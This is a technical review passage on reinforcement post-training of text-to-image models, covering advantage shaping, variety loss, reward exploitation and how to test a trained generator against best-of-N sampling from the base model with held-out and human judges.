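GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards, so it can turn noise in the score into a strong training signal. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of CLIP scores. One group has scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get the same advantages, although the gaps in the second are ten times smaller and more likely to be noise.

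Their method, super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS), does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It takes the difference Δr between an image's reward and the group average, and computes

A = sign(Δr)·|Δr|^(1+γ)

The best image in the first group has ten times the advantage of the best in the second when γ = 0, and 100 times when γ = 1. SLAS then divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which keeps the updates a reasonable size when the scale of the reward changes. These changes add almost no computation and need only the value of the reward.

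Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity, using DanceGRPO with and without the new advantages.

| Test | Base model | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| UniGenBench++, written text in short prompts | 37.6 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

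SLAS avoided most of the damage that DanceGRPO did, but it improved little on the base model. Counting, written text and the score on long prompts remained worse than before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the long-prompt score fell because the training data consisted mainly of short prompts. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had more room to improve, GenEval rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and to 0.53 with SLAS. The comparisons change the normalisation and the exponent together, so they do not show how much the exponent contributes.

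SLAS treats large differences in reward as more trustworthy than small ones. This is reasonable for random noise but not for a successful exploit. If a VLM wrongly gives an image a high reward because it displays the requested number in writing, that reward may be far above the others, and SLAS will reinforce the image more strongly than a linear advantage with the same normalisation would.

Other methods change different parts of the update. Pref-GRPO compares pairs of images within a group, so a tiny lead in score does not automatically become a large advantage. GRPO-Guard adjusts the clipping that limits each update. GARDO selectively penalizes departures from the base model and encourages variety.

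### Preserving variety

A KL penalty can preserve variety, but it lowers the average reward. In the earlier example, correct pictures score 0.1 higher from the side than from above. A penalty with β = 0.1 limits side views to 40% of pictures and leaves the average reward 0.06 below the maximum. With β = 0.02, side views make up 97%, and the average reward is less than 0.003 below the maximum.

If people have no preference between the views, giving up that 0.06 does not make the images worse. The same β would barely limit the generator's learning from a reward that scores correct images a full point above wrong ones. The penalty therefore works best when accidental biases in the score are much smaller than the differences that matter to people.

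The penalty also lowered the score only slightly in Liu and colleagues' PickScore experiment. The generator scored 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it, so it kept 94% of the improvement over the base model, and its images stayed varied.

A more direct remedy is to reward variety. *DiverseGRPO* gives a bonus to images that belong to rarer kinds within a group, and penalises changes more strongly in the early denoising steps, where most of the variety disappears. When the prompt is exact, an image can be rare because it is wrong, such as the only one in the group that shows four cups instead of three, so the bonus should go only to images that pass the check on the prompt. Sampling in proportion to the reward, as DAG does, is another way to keep several kinds of image.

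Chen and colleagues instead try to remove the bias that makes one style win. HPSv2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures, and they noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the scorer lowered the score of such a picture. Their method, D²-Align, replaces the hand-picked word with a learned vector b. The scorer represents the prompt as a vector, and adding or subtracting b gives two new vectors, e_plus and e_minus, each rescaled to length one. D²-Align compares the image with

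e_minus + ω·(e_plus − e_minus)

where ω is greater than 1. It first learns b with the generator frozen, by raising the corrected score of clean images, and then trains the generator on the corrected score with b fixed. Ordinary images already do well under this score, so a glossy style presumably gains less over them.

Chen and colleagues report that D²-Align produced more varied images than Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO and reached high preference scores in fewer steps. Its learned vector also worked better than hand-picked words. But the method needs the scorer's internal vectors and gradients, so it cannot use a VLM available only through a company's API. Adding a word such as "realistic" to the scoring prompt works with any scorer that reads text, but that word would be the wrong correction for a user who asked for a cartoon.

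## Testing whether an optimised generator has improved

Optimisation raises the training reward whether or not the images improve, so that reward cannot be used to test for improvement. In the cups example, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 49% of the images were correct. A fair test needs a held-out judge, meaning a model or person that played no part in the optimisation.

A different model used for evaluation may still share the reward's errors. If one detector counts a partly hidden bowl as a cup, a second detector trained on similar photographs may do the same and pass the images that exploited the first. Agreement between evaluators is stronger evidence of improvement when they work in different ways.

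Held-out judges can also reveal an improvement that does not show up in the training rewards. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on four rewards at once. Some rewards can separate good images from bad ones early in denoising, when only the layout exists, while rewards for fine detail are uninformative until the image is nearly finished. ReCAST therefore gives each reward more weight at the steps where it separates images best, without changing its total weight. This raised the training rewards with one set of four rewards and left them about the same with another, but scores from every held-out judge rose in both cases.

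### One trained image against several base images

In November 2026, Bhatnagar measured how many images a user must generate with the base model and choose among to match one image from a trained generator. The paper calls this number the exchange rate. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained generator was its public Flow-GRPO version, which was trained on the GenEval reward with a KL penalty.

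The test used 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 use objects from the reward's detector's categories but combine them in harder ways than the training prompts do, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects outside those categories, such as a crown or a sunflower. Across both groups, 79 prompts specify a position, such as one object to the left of another.

Two automatic judges checked the images, and an image counted as correct only if both passed it. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector not used in the training, but it uses the same CLIP colour classifier as the GenEval reward. The main picker was a third model, InternVL3.5-8B, which answers one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt.

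Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that fixed the main choices, including the base model's guidance strength, the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single main test. The plan is timestamped but stored in a private repository, which makes it weaker proof than an entry in a public registry.

A single random draw of 16 images would add luck to the result, so the calculation averages over every possible draw from the 32 images generated for each prompt. Sort the 32 images by the picker's score, highest first. Best-of-N returns the image at rank j if the draw includes that image and none of those above it, which happens with probability

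C(32 − j, N − 1) / C(32, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these probabilities over the correct images gives the expected accuracy.

| Images per prompt | Picker | Correct, according to both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the base model | – | 41.2% |
| 16 from the base model | PickScore | 46.5% |
| 16 from the base model | CLIPScore | 47.2% |
| 16 from the base model | VLM | 58.8% |
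| 16 from the base model | Perfect | 75.6% |
| 1 from the trained generator | – | 68.0% |
| 16 from the trained generator | VLM | 77.8% |

The perfect picker uses the judges' verdicts, so it finds an image that passes whenever there is one among those generated. With this picker, the base model needed 7.5 images to match one image from the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). Nobody can run such a picker in practice. With the VLM picker, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind one image from the trained model (5.7 to 12.8), and doubling the number of images to 32 raised its accuracy only to 60.3%. Much of the shortfall arose because the VLM picker often chose a wrong image when a correct one was available. The gap between FLUX.1-dev and a trained version of it was similar, at 8.1 points.

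### How the judge changes the result

The main result depended on the judge. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points ahead when scored by the VLM judge alone, a lead within the margin of error.

Bhatnagar therefore added two human checks. In the first, people labelled two images for every prompt without knowing which generator had made them. One was the VLM picker's choice among 16 images from the base generator, and the other was a random image from the trained generator. The second check repeated this with a new random draw. The table compares the human verdicts with the automatic ones on the same images. A negative difference means the trained generator's image was correct more often.

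| Judge | First check: best-of-16 | First check: trained | Difference | Second check: best-of-16 | Second check: trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 |
| Both automatic judges | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | 57.0% | 67.1% | −10.1 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 58.5% | 68.8% | −10.3 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 78.1% | 74.6% | +3.5 |

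People confirmed that best-of-16 was behind, but by only about half as much as the detector judge indicated. The first check is weaker evidence because it was planned after the automatic judges had disagreed, and its gap is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The second check followed its own plan, written before anyone drew the images, and the 95% interval for its gap is 2.0 to 11.1 points.

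The detector judge overstated the gap because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. In the first check, of the images that people accepted, it passed 89.7% of the trained model's but only 78.9% of the base model's best-of-16 images. Most of the difference came from its colour check. Replacing the CLIP colour classifier with SigLIP, a similar model trained elsewhere, left much of the problem. The generator may have learned to draw colours that this type of classifier recognises easily, but the study did not test that explanation.

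The training reward was even less reliable as a test. On the 258 prompts with objects it recognises, it gave gaps of 15.9 and 17.1 points in the two checks. The official GenEval code gave gaps of 10.9 and 10.1, and people found gaps of 5.8 and 7.0.

The VLM judge made the opposite error. In the first check, among images that people rejected, it passed 34.7% of the best-of-16 images but only 18.8% of the trained ones. The picker had preferred each best-of-16 image to 15 others, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that VLMs miss. The picker and judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, but this cannot fully explain the result, because Idefics3-8B, a VLM from another family, passed 32.2% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 17.7% of the wrong trained ones. A Qwen judge four times as large was similarly lenient. A judge's accuracy on random images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy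 on images that a similar model has selected.

### Prompts with and without a position

The overall gap is an average of two very different results. A third human check tested better ways of choosing among the base images, first with the perfect picker and then with a person who looked through up to eight images and stopped at the first correct one. The table gives the human-judged accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one trained image, in percentage points.

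| Who or what chose the base image | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM picker, 16 images, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| VLM picker, 16 images, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger VLM picker, 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, 8 images | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, 32 images | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
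| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For the 79 prompts that specified a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. For 38 of these prompts, choosing among the base model's eight images could not have helped, because none was correct. For prompts that didn't specify a position, three images from the base model included a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct.

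The trained generator also did worse than best-of-16 on some kinds of counting. For prompts that specify numbers of two kinds of object, such as books and bottles, people judged best-of-16 correct about 37% of the time and the trained generator 18%. This may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts specify a number for only one kind of object. Best-of-16 could have come out ahead overall on a test set with more prompts about counting and fewer about positions.

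These human checks have several limits. Two researchers made nearly all the labels, and most images received only one label, although they agreed on 98 of 100 images that both labelled in the first check. All the checks used the same 398 prompts and drew on the same stored images, so they are not independent repetitions. People judged only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its trained version, so the result for FLUX.1-dev depends only on the automatic judges.

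In the search by a person, the base model also had up to eight chances to pass by mistake, while the trained generator had one. The labellers finished this part a day after its planned deadline. These problems make the tie over all prompts uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the 40-point gap on position prompts, especially since they favour the base model.

### Prompts that only one generator solves

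A higher average can come from solving new prompts or from solving the same prompts more reliably. To separate the two, Bhatnagar drew 128 images from each generator for 156 hard prompts. A prompt counted as hard if at least one generator had got it right in no more than four of 32 images. The other prompts kept their 32 images.

Both generators solved 362 of the 398 prompts at least once, and 13 went unsolved. The trained generator alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3, or 5 after the labellers agreed on rules for doubtful colours and counts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of the 20 prompts that only the trained generator had solved. Eight of the remaining ten combine a position with colours that the objects rarely have, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The base model may have solved a few more, because people checked only the extra images that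 the automatic judges had passed.

The study also tested whether training multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt, as theory predicts at the KL-penalised optimum for a pass-or-fail reward. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied much more between prompts than chance would explain, and it was larger where the base model was weak. A uniform increase would have given the trained generator an accuracy of 61.5%, but its actual accuracy was 68.0%. An exact match with the prediction was unlikely because real training stops before the optimum and uses a graded reward.

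Much of the improvement came early in denoising. On 33 prompts with large gains, 89% of the improvement remained when the trained generator ran only the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model finished the image. When the base model started the image and the trained generator finished it, 30% remained. The early steps set the layout, which fits the large gains on positions.

### Cost and variety

Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt on an A100 graphics card, 16.4 times as long as generating one image with the trained model. Training also uses compute, and Bhatnagar calculates that the time saved over about 134,000 prompts offsets each 1,000 GPU-hours of training. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would take 267,000 prompts to offset. A newer method reportedly reached the same GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster H100 cards.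 Even if each of those hours counts as three A100 hours, about 36,000 prompts would offset the training.

Stopping weak candidates early reduces the compute needed for best-of-16, but the loss of accuracy is easy to misjudge. The setting chosen under the plan cut compute by 69% and lost only 1.2 points of accuracy on 87 practice prompts, but it lost 7.2 points on the 398 test prompts.

Training also reduced variety. The estimated number of clearly different pictures in a set of 32 images for one prompt fell from 4.3 with the base model to 3.1 with the trained generator. Variety fell among correct images as well as wrong ones. The LAION aesthetic predictor gave both generators' images an average score of about 5.4, so by that measure training did not make the images less attractive.

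### When both generators can draw many images

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, studied the same question concurrently but gave both generators the same number of attempts. They generated 128 images for each GenEval 2 prompt and used the benchmark's score, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, both to pick an image and to evaluate it, which is equivalent to using a perfect picker.

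| Generator | Guidance | GenEval | GenEval 2, 1 image | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| QUPO | 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.596 | 0.700 |
| Base model | 1 | 0.23 | 0.100 | 0.238 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
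| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.468 | 0.561 |

Flow-GRPO produced a large gain on GenEval but only a small one on GenEval 2. The base model caught up at about 32 images and was ahead at 128. Stopping training earlier did not prevent this.

Wang and Ying explain the reversal by looking at how training changes the whole range of scores. Let ΔQ(u) be the change in score at quantile u, where u = 0.5 is a typical image for its prompt and u = 0.99 is an image better than 99% of the others. The trained generator's lead with N images is the integral, from u = 0 to u = 1, of

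ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1)

The expected reward weights every quantile equally when a user generates one image, but when the user keeps the best of 128, the top 1% of the generator's images get 72% of the weight. Training that improves typical images but makes the rare best ones worse will therefore help a user who generates one image and hurt a user who picks the best of many.

QUPO trains on a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k scores for k from 1 to 16. An image's advantage depends on how much it raises the best score in a group, which gives rare successes more credit. With one image, QUPO's score rose almost as much as Flow-GRPO's, and its best-of-128 score was still higher than the base model's.

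The two studies' results differ at large N. According to Bhatnagar's judges, the trained generator's lead with a perfect picker shrank from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, but the base model did not overtake it. On the hard prompts, the trained generator still led by 14.1 points with 128 images. The prompts may explain the difference between the studies, because those 398 prompts follow the training templates, while GenEval 2 has its own. Wang and Ying also found the reversal with one VLM as the picker and another as the judge, but they did not have people check the selected images, and a VLM judge can miss a VLM picker's mistakes.

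### Settings that change the score

Small differences in scoring code can change the measured gain. The GenEval reward code used to train Flow-GRPO passes an image's colour channels to the detector in the order red, green, blue, but the detection library takes blue first, as the official GenEval code does. On the 553 GenEval prompts, Bhatnagar found that switching from the training code's order to the official code raised the base model's score from 0.651 to 0.680 and the trained generator's from 0.933 to 0.935. The apparent gain from training therefore fell from 0.282 to 0.255.

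Guidance strength has a larger effect. On GenEval 2, the DiffusionNFT generator, which runs without guidance, scored 0.183 with one image. The base model scored just over half that without guidance, but about the same with guidance.

The best guidance strength also depends on how many images the user generates. On the practice prompts, a strength of 7 was best for single images and for best-of-16 with the VLM picker. With a perfect picker and 32 images, 2.5 was better than 7 (78.2% vs. 75.9%).

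In the GenEval audit, prompt rewriting raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's images that people accepted from 73.1% to 95.3%, so a comparison is unfair if only one generator gets rewritten prompts. But Bhatnagar cites work in which rewording the prompts made Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval, less accurate.

Overlap between training and test prompts makes it hard to tell whether the generator has improved. The 398 test prompts contain new combinations, but they use GenEval's wording, which may favour the trained generator. In a separate test of text rendering, 50 prompts came from Flow-GRPO's test set, and 19 of them specified words that also appear in a training prompt.

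Prompts with new combinations can reveal differences that the training benchmark misses. Liu and colleagues trained generators with and without a KL penalty, and both scored 0.95 on GenEval. On the new prompts, the public version with the penalty was correct 68.5% of the time, and the public version without it was correct 58.1% of the time. The two versions may differ in other ways, such as the length of training, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the gap.

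### Training on GenEval 2

GenEval 2 was a held-out test for the generators in the table above, but it stops being one when a developer trains on it. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GenEval 2's templates to write 20,000 training prompts, trained on the GenEval 2 score and then tested on the benchmark's 800 official prompts.

Flow-GRPO limits each update by clipping the importance ratio, which depends partly on the random noise added at each step. Flow-DPPO instead uses the KL divergence between the old and new versions of that step, which does not depend on the noise. It blocks an update only if this divergence is already above a limit and the update would move the generator further from the old version.

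The table shows results with the GenEval 2 score as the only reward. The last two columns give preference scores on separate prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Flow-DPPO here uses CPS, a sampler that adds less noise.

| Base model | Training | GenEval 2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
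| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 20.50 | 0.246 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | None | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Flow-DPPO with CPS | 92.6 | 20.79 | 0.272 |

The trained FLUX.2 model scores 92.6 on the benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6. FLUX.2 was trained with the same templates and scoring method as the test, and Gemini was not, so the scores do not mean that FLUX.2 follows prompts twice as well. Some of FLUX.2's gain from training is probably real, but the benchmark can no longer measure how much.

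Methods with similar benchmark scores can differ in the other columns. On FLUX.2, Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard are less than two points apart on GenEval 2. But on the separate prompts, Flow-GRPO raised both preference scores, while GRPO-Guard lowered them well below the base model's. When Ping and colleagues added CLIP similarity, PickScore and HPSv2 to the reward, preference scores improved, but no method scored above 57.7 on GenEval 2.

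Papers also report different starting scores for the same model. Ping and colleagues report a GenEval 2 score of 12.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while Wang and Ying report 18.0 with guidance and 10.0 without. Neither paper explains the difference, so a developer should measure the base model again under the same settings as the trained generator.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the prompts, settings, judges and main comparison before generating test images. The cheaper version of best-of-16 looked almost free on 87 practice prompts but lost 7.2 points on the test.
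2. Test on prompts whose wording and content both differ from the training prompts. Flow-GRPO's score rose by 0.32 on GenEval but by less than 0.06 on GenEval 2.
3. Give the base model its best guidance strength, and use the same prompt wording for both generators. Guidance alone raised the base model's GenEval 2 score from 0.100 to 0.180.
4. Use judges that differ in kind from both the reward and the picker, and have people check the selected images without knowing their source. On the same images, the automatic judges put best-of-16 anywhere from 10.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, while people put it 5.5 behind.
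5. Report each type of prompt separately. In the first human check, best-of-16 was 37 points behind on positions and 2 points ahead on everything else.
6. Include best-of-N from the base model, and state the picker and the cost. Without a position in the prompt, a person needed only three base images to match one trained image.
7. Measure variety and image quality as well as accuracy. GRPO-Guard more than tripled FLUX.2's score on GenEval 2 while lowering its preference scores on other prompts.
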